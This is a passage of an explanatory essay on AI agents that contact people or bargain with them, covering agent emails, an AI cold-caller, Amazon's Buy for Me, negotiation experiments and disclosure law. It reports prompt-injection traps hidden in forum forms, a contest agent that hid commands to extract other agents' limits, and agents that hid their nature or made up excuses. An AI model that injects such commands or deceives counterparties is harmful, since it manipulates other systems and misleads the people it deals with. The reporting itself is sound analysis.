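The first, which signed itself Tenner, described itself as a Claude model with a server, $4.75 in a cryptocurrency wallet and 24 hours to turn that into $10. Its operator had given it three rules, one of which was never to claim to be human if someone sincerely asked. Later in the email, Tenner described this rule as a duty to declare itself an AI in the first line of everything it posts. That is much stricter, because the first version would let an agent avoid mentioning that it was an AI until someone asked.

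Tenner complained that websites offer no way in for a bot that wants to identify itself as one. Their defences blocked it whether or not it did so, and it argued that "every incentive in that design points toward concealment." People who admit to drafting with AI face a similar problem, because readers trust them less. Tenner had more success with email. It set up its own mail server without buying a domain name or giving a phone number, and six of its seven messages got through. A smaller mail host with stricter checks refused the other one.

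The second email was about people trying to keep agents out. Its sender had surveyed Lemmy, a network of independently run discussion forums, and found 257 that require newcomers to fill in an application. Eight of these had a trap for AI hidden in the form. The form on the largest of the eight told any bot to ignore the questions and answer 24+24, an instruction that a careless model would follow but a person would skip. Another form used invisible characters for its instruction. The sender said it had not applied to any of the forums, because the traps were there to catch fake applications.

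These numbers come from the agent, but the practice shows that the forum owners had no ordinary way to tell agents they weren't welcome, so they resorted to tricks. As the agent pointed out, the tricks catch only naive models, and a private person with an email address can't use them at all. In a comment under Schneier's post, one reader suggested spreading the word online that he doesn't answer agents, so that the next models would learn it in training.

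Schneier called the emails "vaguely coherent" and remarked that humans write to him in the same way. He didn't say that the emails were unwelcome. Researchers who study whether AI could be conscious have been getting messages too. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are now emailing researchers on their own*, published the same day, reports several cases, including an agent that assured its reader it wasn't trying to convince anyone of anything. These researchers may find such emails harder to ignore than anyone else would, because the sender might be an example of what they study.

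In *When the Senders Are Machines*, Kgomo describes an email that the philosopher Toby Ord received from an agent calling itself a journalist named Sam Ellis. The agent was asking about other agents that write to researchers for help or money. It said that a human reviewed its decisions about what to publish, but Kgomo points out that this doesn't mean a human had approved writing to Ord.

Kgomo himself received a letter about his publishing tool on 8 September from Christopher, an agent from a service called iLands. The agent wrote that he had misjudged his competitors and offered to sell him a short memo on the subject. It disclosed that it was an AI and added that "no is a complete answer." A week earlier, the founder of another software business, DB Pro, had published two similar approaches. In one, an agent offered competitor research for $20.

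Christopher's letter was considerate by the standards of sales email, and Kgomo found it unsettling for that reason. He can delete a generic pitch after half a sentence, but he had to think about a specific criticism of his product before dismissing it. If many agents write this well, each letter may deserve more time than he has. The anti-spam organisation Spamhaus defines spam as email that is both unsolicited and sent in bulk, but someone who receives one tailored letter can't tell from it whether many others were sent.

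### A caller named Daniel

In May 2026 a presenter on ABC Radio in Brisbane described a phone call she had received shortly before going on air. A voice that introduced itself as Daniel tried to talk to her about selling property, and it took her several minutes to realise that she wasn't talking to a person. According to the ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026), Daniel didn't say at first that it was an AI or that the call was being recorded, although in Australia callers must generally announce a recording before the conversation starts.

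Jean Burgess, who studies digital media at the centre, a research group on automated decision-making, compared the agent to call-centre staff told to stick to a script. A company can instruct a model to stay in its role and steer every conversation back to the sale. People who ask directly what is calling them may then not get a clear answer. Burgess was describing how such systems usually work and hadn't seen Daniel's instructions, but her point weakens any rule that an agent need only say it is a machine if asked.

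The presenter might have resented a cold call from a human Daniel just as much, but she would have known within seconds what sort of call it was. Many people stay on the line with a cold caller out of politeness, which they might not extend to software. The ADM+S Centre also expects people to grow suspicious of genuine callers, especially those whose speech sounds unusual to them.

### Shops that never joined Amazon

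An agent can also impose itself on a business by buying from it. In April 2025, Amazon introduced Buy for Me in its shopping app. When shoppers search for something Amazon doesn't sell, the app may show them the product from another company's website. If they press a button, an AI agent orders it from that website using their name, address and card details.

Around the end of the year, small shops discovered that Amazon was showing their products without their agreement. Angie Chua, who runs the California stationery company Bobo Design Studio, noticed orders from unfamiliar email addresses that turned out to belong to Amazon. After she posted about it, well over a hundred other businesses told her they were in the same position. Some complained that listings had the wrong details or were for goods they no longer had in stock.

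Amazon replied that it had used public information from the shops' own websites, that the feature brought them new customers, and that any business could opt out by email. Much of that is fair. A shop that puts its goods online invites the public to buy them, these shops were paid the prices they had set, and few shopkeepers would claim a right to know who typed in the order.

But besides buying from the shops, Amazon had listed their goods in its own store, where customers might blame a shop for a mistake in a listing it hadn't written. Chua had deliberately stayed off Amazon, and she couldn't opt out until she knew about the listings. Amazon could easily have asked the shops first, since it had found their websites and could have found their email addresses there.

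Amazon doesn't accept the same treatment from others. Constantin reports that it has blocked Muse from shopping on its site. A company of Amazon's size can detect and block another firm's agent, but a stationery shop usually can't.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Did the agent disclose that it was AI? | Did anyone ask the counterparty first? | Who bore the cost? | Could the counterparty refuse? |
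|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplex demonstration (2018) | No | No | Staff, a few minutes each | Only by hanging up on an apparent customer |
| Google's pricing calls (from 2025) | Yes, at the start | No | Staff who answer | Yes, by hanging up or opting out of later calls |
| AI Village email to Rob Pike (2025) | Yes | No | Pike, in time and irritation | Only after reading it |
| Amazon's Buy for Me (2025) | Not in advance | No | Shops, in faulty listings and orders | Yes, by email, once they found out |
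| "Daniel" (2026) | Not at first | No | The presenter, several minutes before a broadcast | Yes, by hanging up |
| Emails to Schneier and Kgomo (2026) | Yes | No | The recipients, in reading time | Yes, by ignoring them |
| Muse keyboard sale (2026) | Apparently not | No | The buyer, a wasted drive; Robb, a bad rating and a stranger at his building | He could have dropped the deal, but didn't know about the AI |

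Nobody asked for consent first in any of these cases. That is hard to avoid with a first email or phone call, because asking a stranger for permission already means contacting him. The most an agent can do is say that it is an AI, keep the message short and accept a refusal. But in the keyboard sale, Muse was already talking to the buyer and could have asked whether he minded dealing with software, and Amazon could have written to the shops before it listed their goods through Buy for Me.

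Disclosure made the most difference when the person dealing with the agent had to decide something. The keyboard buyer had to decide whether to drive across town, and the presenter had to decide whether to stay on the line. Disclosure changed very little for Pike, who had nothing to decide.

### How much a few stories can prove

Robb has an audience for his technology reviews, Schneier has a widely read blog, Pike is famous among programmers, and the presenter had a radio show. Most people who get a strange call from a machine have no such platform, and their experiences rarely reach the press. Reporters also prefer stories about a stranger on the doorstep to stories about a keyboard sold without trouble. Muse has millions of users, so one bad sale is almost no evidence of how often its sales go wrong.

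Selection also works in the other direction, because a buyer who never finds out that an agent sold him a keyboard can't report it. Nearly all the emails that recipients have published came from agents that identified themselves as AI, but this doesn't show that most agents do, since people tend not to notice the ones that don't.

The evidence is thin for some cases. Most of what is known about the keyboard buyer's evening comes from Robb and Muse, and the Associated Press seems to have interviewed only the seller. For the letters to Schneier and Ord, the evidence is what the senders wrote about themselves, and a person might have written one of the letters as a joke. Kgomo notes that he couldn't tell from Christopher's text how much the agent had planned or whether a person had checked it.

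A single well-documented case can still refute a general claim. Pike's reaction shows that a person may object to a message even when it is openly from an AI. The keyboard sale shows that a user can approve an agent's permissions without knowing what it will do to other people. Neither case shows that such things are common, or that most recipients would mind.

Measuring how common these contacts are would require delivery records over a fixed period, as Kgomo says of agents' emails. Researchers would also have to survey a random sample of the people contacted, including those who hadn't realised they were dealing with an agent. Google and Meta presumably have much of the delivery data. Invoca's count is the nearest public equivalent, and it covers one type of call from one company over five months.

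## Does it matter in a negotiation that one side is a model?

The man who drove across Toronto for a keyboard lost an evening. Someone who haggles with an AI agent can also lose money and may never find out, because a poor price looks the same whether a person or a model proposed it.

### A lamp for $10 to $20

Suppose Ana wants a second-hand desk lamp. She would pay up to $20, the price of a new one. The seller would take $10, which a dealer has already offered him. Any price in between leaves both of them better off than no deal, so they have $10 of gain to divide. A price of $15 would split that gain evenly.

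Neither knows the other's limit. Say the seller thinks Ana's limit is equally likely to be anything from $10 to $20, and he has to name one final price, p. She accepts with a probability of (20 − p)/10, and he then gains p − 10, so his average gain is (p − 10)(20 − p)/10. That average is highest at $15, where he gains $5 half the time. Asking for $18 would gain him $8, but only one time in five.

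Now he hands the sale to an agent, which chats with Ana in his name. It asks when she needs the lamp and whether she has looked at new ones. She says that school starts on Monday and that the nearest shop is an hour away by bus. The agent works out that her limit must be between $18 and $20. It asks for $18, which she is sure to accept, whereas asking for $19 would lose the sale half the time. Ana pays $18 and gains $2 instead of $5.

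A human seller could have asked the same questions, but few people would spend an hour on them to earn another $3. Most would accept $15. The agent's hour costs the seller almost nothing, and it can question thirty other buyers at the same time. Ana has other uses for her evening, so at some point she sensibly gives up a dollar to finish. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) note in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* that human negotiators change their behaviour with fatigue, emotion and the other side's behaviour. Agents do so less. They can hold their position against an emotional appeal and start the next negotiation without being tired from the last.

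If Ana had known she was negotiating with a model, she could have avoided mentioning Monday, and the seller's best price would still have been $15. She could also have made one offer and stopped replying, asked to speak to the owner, or sent an agent of her own. People play differently when they know. In *Human Trust of AI Agents*, Schneier quotes the abstract of a laboratory experiment that used a guessing game. Perfectly rational players would all choose zero in this game. Participants chose lower numbers against language models than against people, mainly because more of them chose zero.

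Knowing about the agent was therefore worth up to $3 to Ana, though the seller didn't necessarily wrong her by that amount. Nobody has a right to an unskilled opponent, and a shrewd human dealer who read her equally well could have fairly charged $18. Her complaint is that she guarded against the wrong kind of opponent, because she assumed, as anyone would, that the seller also wanted to finish haggling and get on with his evening.

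This complaint applies mostly to agents. A drafting assistant could suggest the same questions and the same $18, but the seller would still have to approve the messages, and his patience would run out too. A mail filter that highlights "needs it by Monday" only points out something Ana told him.

### Can agents read a buyer this well?

*TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test for negotiating agents, tells the model to infer the other side's hidden limit from their prices and language, and never to reveal its own.

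So far, the experimental results favor Ana more than the theory does. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five language models haggle with copies of themselves over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In some trials, one side knew both limits and the other knew only a range. Game theory predicts that the informed side will take most of the gain, but it got less than half with all five models. When the seller knew both limits, buyers running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 70 percent of the gain, which would mean a price of about $13 for Ana's lamp. The uninformed models tended to make more extreme opening offers than the informed ones, which also conceded more.

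In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues found a similar weakness in bargaining over several issues at once. Models given information about the other side's preferences used it accurately in their reasoning but did not reliably get better deals. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply contracts, found that giving the buyer a more capable model did not necessarily get the buyer a better deal and tended to make the outcomes more balanced. Some of the older, smaller models in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) revealed their own limits early, against instructions. The "lowball" price that Muse accepted for the keyboard would fit this pattern.

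A person who unknowingly haggles with an ordinary agent may therefore get a bargain. But agents can be built to bargain harder. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, compared 216 people with language models and with Bayesian agents, which are programs built to calculate probabilities. The Bayesian agents gained the most, by making aggressive proposals that other players often rejected. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small open model to maximise its own profit, it struck better deals and became less honest. A company that advertises better deals has a reason to train its agents this way.

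Most of these experiments set models against models, so they don't show how much a tired human would give away. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) measures the loss from a slip, though the side that slips is again a model. When a single disclosing sentence was added to an agent's side of a negotiation, its user lost about 0.3 of the normalised surplus, the same share of the gain that Ana lost by mentioning Monday.

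### Contests between agents

The largest body of evidence comes from a competition between AI negotiating agents. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write the agents' instructions. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and each negotiated with every other over a chair sale, a job offer and a rental lease. This produced about 120,000 negotiations, and Vaccaro and Curhan report more than 180,000 in the 2026 version of the study.

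Friendly agents reached more deals than assertive ones but gained less from each. The assertive agents also asked more direct questions, which may have helped them gather information. One of the agents that gained the most used a trick that works only on software. It hid commands in its messages that made other agents reveal what they would accept, then objected to any worse offer. Ana would probably see through such a message, but an agent bargaining for her might not.

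The agents that negotiated against it gave it ratings in the bottom 4 percent. The overall winner was instructed to work out its goals, its price limits and the other side's likely priorities before making an offer. It ranked in the 93rd percentile for how much it took and the 97th for how satisfied its counterparts were. Because an agent can take a large share and still leave the other side satisfied, satisfaction is a poor test of whether someone got a fair deal.

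Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows the same thing with real belongings. In December 2025 the company set up a marketplace for 69 of its employees in San Francisco. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then handled all the negotiation without checking back with them. In the round that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Anthropic also ran two rounds in which it randomly assigned each person's agent either Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

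The participants didn't notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred the results of their Opus round and 11 preferred those of their Haiku round, a split that could easily be due to chance.

Everyone in this market had agreed to let AI bargain for them and knew the other side was AI too. They didn't know which model each side had, even though the model affected the price. They would have learned nothing useful from a notice saying only "you are dealing with an AI." But the participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and Anthropic had done little to make the market competitive. Strangers with more at stake might watch prices more closely, or they might lose more.

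### When people know

Telling people that they are dealing with a machine can have a large effect. In a 2019 field experiment, described in *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from a chatbot or a human. *Are Chatbots Catching Up To Human Salesmen?*, by Leeuwis, reports that an online financial company in Asia was offering good borrowers a loan renewal, with a promotion that expired in 24 hours. It also reports that 97 percent of customers did not realise that the chatbot was a machine.

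An undisclosed chatbot sold as well as the company's best staff and four times as well as inexperienced staff. When customers were told at the start that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by 79.7 percent. More than half of those customers hung up, and the rest were curt and bought less. They considered the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although only the disclosure had changed. Telling customers after they had decided did little harm to sales, and Leeuwis recommends this timing to marketers. It doesn't help customers, because they learn the fact too late to use it in their decision.

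The calls followed a tight script and nobody haggled, so the experiment shows how much customers care about who is calling, but not what they would have paid. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied calls to borrowers who had fallen behind on payments and found AI substantially less effective than human callers. A year later, borrowers whom AI had called first had still repaid 1 percent less of the original late payment than those who had dealt only with humans. In an earlier version of the paper, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) suggested that promises made to an AI may feel less binding.

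Both sides can benefit when a person doesn't know they are dealing with a machine. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player is tempted to exploit the other but both do better if both cooperate. Half played with a person and half with a bot. In each group, the researchers told some participants the truth about their partner and told the rest the opposite.

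People cooperated in 46 percent of rounds with bots and 41 percent with humans. The bot did best when people thought it was human. Believing that their partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, which erased the bot's advantage. This prejudice persisted through 50 rounds of play, and it also persisted among another 190 participants who were told that people do better if they treat the bot like a human. Those who cooperated more also tended to earn more, so some participants probably lost money because they knew their partner was a bot.

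This is the best argument for hiding an agent, but hiding it makes consent difficult. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues point out that a bot can't ask someone for permission to pass as human, because asking would reveal that it is a bot. People could only agree in advance to a general policy of being deceived in certain situations. That might be reasonable for a game in which both players gain from cooperation. It is harder to see why Ana would agree to it when negotiating the price of a lamp, where each extra dollar for the seller comes from her.

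*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) isolated the effect of labelling a negotiator as AI. The experiment put 2,234 Americans into groups of three to divide 12 points repeatedly, with real money at stake. At least two of the three had to agree on a split. The screen labelled some players as AI to the others, but every player was human and none knew their own label.

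In mixed groups, the supposed AIs earned about 18 percent less per round than the players labelled human, £0.73 against £0.88. When human-labelled players faced one opponent of each kind, their opening proposals gave 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". Players also left the "AIs" out of deals more often, but most of the earnings gap came from worse terms in the deals the "AIs" joined. The gap was about the same when the instructions described the AI as acting for a human. In two-player deals, people kept only slightly more for themselves when the other player was an "AI", and that difference could be due to chance.

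These results give a landlord an incentive to set up his agent so that it doesn't disclose that it is a model. If it does, Ana may offer less or hold out longer.

Walmart negotiates with some suppliers openly through a chatbot. Vaccaro and colleagues mention that in 2022 it began using software from the company Pactum to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff couldn't have handled one by one. Because suppliers know they are chatting with a machine, they can show an offer to a colleague, answer the next morning, skip the pleasantries and refuse without worrying about offending a buyer. But a supplier has strong reasons to keep talking to Walmart, whereas a customer who gets a sales call can hang up. Openness has the fewest drawbacks for a party the other side can't ignore, which may be why it worked for Walmart. By that logic, it would have few drawbacks for Ana's landlord too.

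### Whom does the deal bind?

Agency law has long governed people who bargain for others. The *principal* is the person for whom someone acts, the *agent* is the one acting, and the *third party* is the person the agent deals with. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains the rules of agency law and examines how well they fit software.

An agent has *actual authority* to do what the principal told him to do, plus whatever he can reasonably understand the task to include. If his principal tells him to send a document overnight for up to $100, he can choose the courier, but he may owe the difference if he spends $150. *Apparent authority* protects the third party. If a company gives someone the title and business cards of a vice-president, it may have to honour a large contract he signs, even if it had privately forbidden him to sign it.

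Sometimes an agent hides that he is acting for someone else. A developer who wants a whole street may send someone to buy the houses one at a time in his own name, so that the owners don't raise their prices. The developer is an *undisclosed principal*. The third party, here a homeowner, can hold the agent to the contract as if it were his own, because he is the only buyer she knew about.

Ana's situation is the reverse. She knows the principal, her landlord, but doesn't know that an agent is writing under his name. The rules on undisclosed principals let a third party check whether the person behind a deal can pay, which isn't Ana's worry. They also give the third party someone to sue, because a human agent who exceeds his authority is liable for the third party's losses, but software has no money and no legal liability.

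Apparent authority doesn't fit well either. It requires the third party to reasonably believe that someone may act for the principal, and Ana doesn't believe anyone is acting for him. A court would probably just treat messages from an account he gave the software access to as his own.

In the United States, two programs can also form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed the terms, under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted. In *Anumati*, a proposal for recording what agents agree to, Kadaboina (2026) writes that such contracts bind the human principal even if he is unaware of them. Section 14 also covers contracts between a program and a person. So the landlord can't escape the lease at 6 percent by saying he never read it, nor can Ana just because no human made the offer.

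Section 14 gives the example of a person who does something that she knows, or has reason to know, will make the program complete the transaction. Clicking "buy" in an online shop fits this well, because the customer can see that she is dealing with software, which Ana couldn't. But the law gives this only as an example and doesn't make such knowledge a general condition. Another section lets a person undo a slip, such as ordering 11 lamps instead of 1, if the program gave her no chance to correct it, but this doesn't help someone who typed what she meant.

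### Undoing the deal

UETA leaves open whether Ana can get out of a contract because of what the agent told her, so she would turn to the ordinary law of misrepresentation. Under the general American rule, a person can undo a contract if the other side's false statement of fact led her to agree and she was justified in relying on it. The statement must also be either fraudulent or *material*, meaning it would likely persuade a reasonable person, or the speaker knew it would likely persuade her.

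If the lamp agent writes, "Someone else has offered me $17", and nobody has, Ana would have a good case, just as she would against a human seller. A false "I can't go below $18" is probably safe, because the law usually tolerates bluffing about one's own limit. Agents also invent details. In Project Deal, one excused a slow reply by saying life had got busy with moving into a new place. That probably affected nobody's decision, but a false claim like "I'm moving on Friday, so this is the last day" might.

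The outcome is less clear if the only falsehood is about who is writing. If Ana asks whether she is talking to the seller himself and the agent falsely says yes, she wouldn't have to prove that a program meant to deceive her, because a material falsehood is enough. The experiment by Luo and colleagues would help her show that it was material, since so many customers refused to buy once they knew they were dealing with a program.

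If she never asks, her case is weaker. Silence doesn't usually count as a false statement in law, though there are exceptions for half-truths and active concealment. She would have to argue that a message sent from the landlord's account and signed with his name amounts to a statement that he wrote it.

Marek, who refuses to deal with machines, would have a stronger legal case if he had told the landlord so, because the landlord would then know that it mattered to him. The law gives him less protection than Dougherty's deal-breaker argument would, since an objection he keeps to himself counts only if a reasonable person would share it. Under agency law, a third party can undo a contract if the agent falsely denied having a principal and either the agent or the principal had notice that the third party would refuse to deal with that principal. Courts could apply the same reasoning to a user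 who hides his AI agent from someone he knows would refuse to deal with it.

Even a successful claim may not be worth much. Ana would return the lamp and get her $18 back, but she wouldn't get the lamp for $15. If she undid the lease, she would again face an 8 percent increase. She would also have to find out about the agent and then act promptly.

### Do only the terms matter?

A sceptic could say that none of this should concern Ana. She thought the lamp was worth $20 and got it for $18. If the price was acceptable, it doesn't matter who typed the messages. The law even lets the developer conceal their identity by using a buyer to keep prices down. And the experiments suggest that people who know they are dealing with a machine often react out of prejudice, sometimes to their own disadvantage.

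The argument that it doesn't matter is convincing when the price is fixed. A shop that sells a lamp at its listed price gets the same money whether the buyer is a person or an agent, which is why the orders themselves were the smallest complaint about Amazon's Buy for Me.

The argument fails when the parties haggle, because knowing who is on the other side can change the terms. When Godazgar and colleagues changed only a label, the division of the money changed too. So even someone who cares only about the price has a reason to know. The developer's trick doesn't support the argument, because the homeowners also lose money by not knowing. They at least know that they are bargaining with a person whose time is limited.

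The question is harder if the terms would have been the same without the model. Suppose the landlord in person would also have settled at 6 percent for two years. Ana would then have lost no money, but she would still have told a program about her family, believing she was telling him. Marek would still have had a conversation he would have refused. These are real complaints, but they are much smaller without a financial loss, and most people who buy a lamp would probably shrug them off.

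With the lease, though, nobody can assume the terms would have been the same. Ana had asked her landlord to drop the increase, and he had told the agent to accept nothing below 5 percent. The agent had no authority to drop it, however well she argued that evening. A human assistant in that position could have told her she would have to ask the landlord. Ana had no reason to ask him because she thought she was already talking to him.

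## Which laws require disclosure, and who is left out?

Ana could have learned from one line at the top of the agent's first message that she wasn't writing to her landlord. The European Union's AI Act has required such a disclosure since 2 August 2026. In the United States, whether the law requires one depends on the state, on who is selling to whom, and sometimes on whether Ana asks.

### Article 50 of the AI Act

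Article 50(1) applies to AI systems that interact directly with people. Their providers must design them so that people learn they are dealing with AI no later than the start of the interaction. A company therefore can't follow Leeuwis's recommendation that marketers wait to tell customers until after they have decided.

Most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. But the Commission wrote them for the authorities that enforce the Act, so those authorities will probably start from them.

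Paragraph 31 covers agents that make bookings, manage correspondence, negotiate or buy things. It protects both the user and the other people an agent interacts with during its task. The agent should disclose that it is AI and on whose behalf it is acting. A provider often can't know whether its agent will interact with a person. For example, a clerk may or may not read a form the agent fills in. The provider should then build the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person, including someone responding on behalf of a company.

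The duty to name the user goes further than the article, which only requires telling people that they are interacting with AI. It would also hold software to a stricter standard than people. An AI agent buying for a property developer would have to name the developer, though a human buyer need not. Someone can ring five vets to compare prices without saying who she is, but her AI agent would apparently have to name her. A court might decide that the Commission has read too much into the article.

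The Commission gives an AI label at the top of an email and a spoken statement at the start of a call as examples of adequate notice. It considers terms and conditions inadequate on their own because people often don't read them. Ana is even less likely to know them, since she never agreed to any terms with her landlord's provider. Calling the agent an "assistant" is too vague, and so is a general statement that a website's services use AI.

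One prominent notice is usually enough, though the Commission expects reminders in riskier conversations, such as those about financial advice or complaints. The agent must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks, or when the conversation suggests that the person thinks it is human. If Ana wrote, "Thank you for answering me yourself so late in the evening," the agent would have to correct her.

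Notice isn't required if the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. Another exception covers systems that the law authorises for investigating crime. The Commission wants to limit the first exception to cases where there is "almost no doubt left", such as a coding assistant available only to professional programmers. A chatbot on a shop's help page doesn't qualify. The guidelines also reject the argument that everyone knows about chatbots and agents, since people may know that they exist and still fail to recognise one. The experiments on recognising AI-written text support this. An agent that can write to anybody will therefore rarely qualify for the first exception.

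### Filters and drafts

Ana would get no notice about the summary of her first email. Under paragraph 30, a system interacts with people only if it can hold an exchange with them, and the Commission lists spam filters, transcription tools and text autocompletion among the systems outside the article. It doesn't list email summaries, but only the landlord sees the summary, so if the software interacts with anyone, it interacts with him, and he already knows about it. Any rights Ana has over the processing of her email come from data protection and interception law.

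The article also leaves out most AI-assisted drafting. It covers only direct interactions, which excludes cases where a human stands between the AI and the recipient, such as a customer service employee who uses AI to help write to customers. Under the guidelines, AI-written replies are exempt if humans have "properly reviewed and sent" them as the main participants in the conversation, but the mere possibility of human review does not justify omitting the notice.

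The landlord changed one word, so it is unclear whether his review was proper. The Commission doesn't accept a superficial grammar check as human review under a different duty, which covers published text on matters of public interest. DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026), a law firm's reading of the guidelines, explains that the reviewer needs the competence, time and authority to change or reject the text. If the same standard applied to private letters, many AI-drafted emails would need a notice. But Article 50(1) puts the duty on the provider, which can't tell whether a user has thought about a draft or just tapped "send". The provider could put a notice on every draft, including those the user has rewritten, or on none. Providers will presumably choose none, and the exemption gives them a fair argument for that choice.

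Article 50(2) may help Ana a little. It requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect. Systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Correcting grammar doesn't require a mark, but DLA Piper notes that summarising a text does. The drafted reply should therefore carry a mark, which Ana could in principle find with a detection tool if she had a reason to check and the mark survived the landlord's edits. DLA Piper also points out that a missing mark doesn't prove that a human wrote the text.

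### Who has to comply

Article 50(1) puts the duty on providers, so when the landlord uses an agent that conceals what it is, the company that supplied the agent, not the landlord, violates it. This is sensible because one company can build a notice into millions of agents, while millions of users would each have to remember to give one.

The Act imposes no duties on people who use AI for a purely personal, non-professional activity. This exemption would cover someone selling a single lamp, but not the landlord, who earns rent regularly. It removes only the user's duties, so the provider must still make sure that the lamp seller's agent identifies itself. It is less clear who, if anyone, has that duty when the seller builds his own agent from free components. Article 50 imposes no duty on the makers of components that aren't AI systems in themselves, and the guidelines' example of a provider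 that builds a system for its own use is an organisation, not a private individual.

Providers outside the EU must comply too if people in the EU receive their systems' output, but the guidelines make allowances for incidental or unforeseeable use. If Ana lived in Berlin and her landlord in Chicago used an agent that its provider doesn't offer in the EU, the provider could argue that his messages to her were incidental. A provider couldn't argue this about an agent on sale in the EU, such as OpenAI's Dots.

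The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or whichever is lower, for small and medium-sized companies). The authorities' enforcement powers also began on 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026). National authorities share enforcement with the Commission's AI Office, which supervises systems whose provider also makes the underlying model. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the authorities. But a fine wouldn't lower Ana's rent, and she would have to rely on contract law to undo the lease.

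### California, Utah, Maine and Colorado

No American state has a rule as broad as the EU's. The four best-known state laws differ in what triggers the duty to disclose, who bears it and what happens if someone ignores it.

California passed its bot law, SB 1001, in 2018. According to CalMatters' *AB 410* (2025), it bans using a bot online to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity, with the intent to deceive them about a message's content to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who discloses their bot is not liable. The law has no penalty clause, so public prosecutors have to rely on the state's general law against unfair competition.

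The landlord could easily escape this law. A prosecutor would have to prove intent to mislead Ana, and the landlord may never have thought about it. A lease also may not count as a sale of goods or services. According to LegiList's *AB 410* (2025), an online account counts as a bot only if it is automated and a person is behind practically none of what it does. The landlord's agent writes from an account he also uses himself, so that account probably isn't a bot. The definition fits the fake social media profiles of 2018 better than an agent like Muse, which acts under its user's identity.

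In 2025, Assembly member Lori Wilson tried to widen the law with a bill, AB 410. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) explains that legislators in 2018 worried mainly about commercial and political deception, and that generative AI has since led to many more bots. The bill would have required bots that communicated autonomously to identify themselves in their first message, whatever the subject, and to answer later questions about their identity truthfully. *AB 410 (Wilson)* records that Microsoft supported the bill and that no opposition had arrived in time. AGORA's *California AB 410* (2025) gives the proposed penalty as $1,000 per violation.

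California's Assembly passed AB 410 by 77 votes to 2, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025). The Senate Committee on Appropriations then warned of unknown but potentially significant costs to the courts in *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025). It held the bill on 29 August 2025, which usually kills a bill in the state.

The state did pass a narrower law, which the governor signed on 28 September 2026 (text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609*, 2026). The law covers customer service chatbots at businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These businesses may not present a chatbot as human, and must disclose that it is a chatbot if a reasonable person would probably be misled. During business hours, they must also try in good faith to connect a customer who asks for a human within 15 minutes, or give them an appointment within one business day. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties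 of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for later ones. Like most Californian laws signed in 2026, it should take effect on 1 January 2027.

Under the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a supplier that uses AI to deal with someone about a consumer transaction generally has to disclose this only if the person clearly and unambiguously asks. A supplier is, roughly, someone who regularly sells or leases to consumers. People in licensed occupations have to disclose without being asked, but only in high-risk interactions, such as those involving health data or financial advice. The state can impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation, and a court can order a violator to give money it received to the people it harmed. A supplier can't defend itself by saying that the AI made the unlawful statement. An amendment moved the law's automatic repeal to July 2027, according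 to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah’s 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025), so the law may not last.

Utah's law would help a customer who suspects that a sales agent is an AI, even if the agent has been told to stay in its role, as Jean Burgess feared the cold caller Daniel had been. It does nothing for someone with no suspicion, and the research on drafted messages found that people don't allow for the possibility of AI use until someone mentions it. The law also protects a supplier from enforcement if its AI identifies itself at the start of the conversation and throughout it.

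Maine's law is simpler and probably the most useful to Ana. The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) forbids using a chatbot or other computer technology in trade with a consumer in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking they are dealing with a human, unless the consumer gets a clear and conspicuous notice. The duty falls on the person using the technology, regardless of their intent or whether the consumer asked. A breach counts as an unfair trade practice. The attorney general can sue over it, as Maine House Democrats noted when the bill was before the legislature, and consumers who lose money can sometimes sue under Maine's unfair trade law.

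Colorado's 2024 AI law included a broader rule that would have required businesses to tell each consumer who interacted with an AI system that it was AI, as Counsel Stack's *Disclosure of an artificial intelligence system to consumer* (2026) shows. The rule was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but the state repealed the law in May and replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

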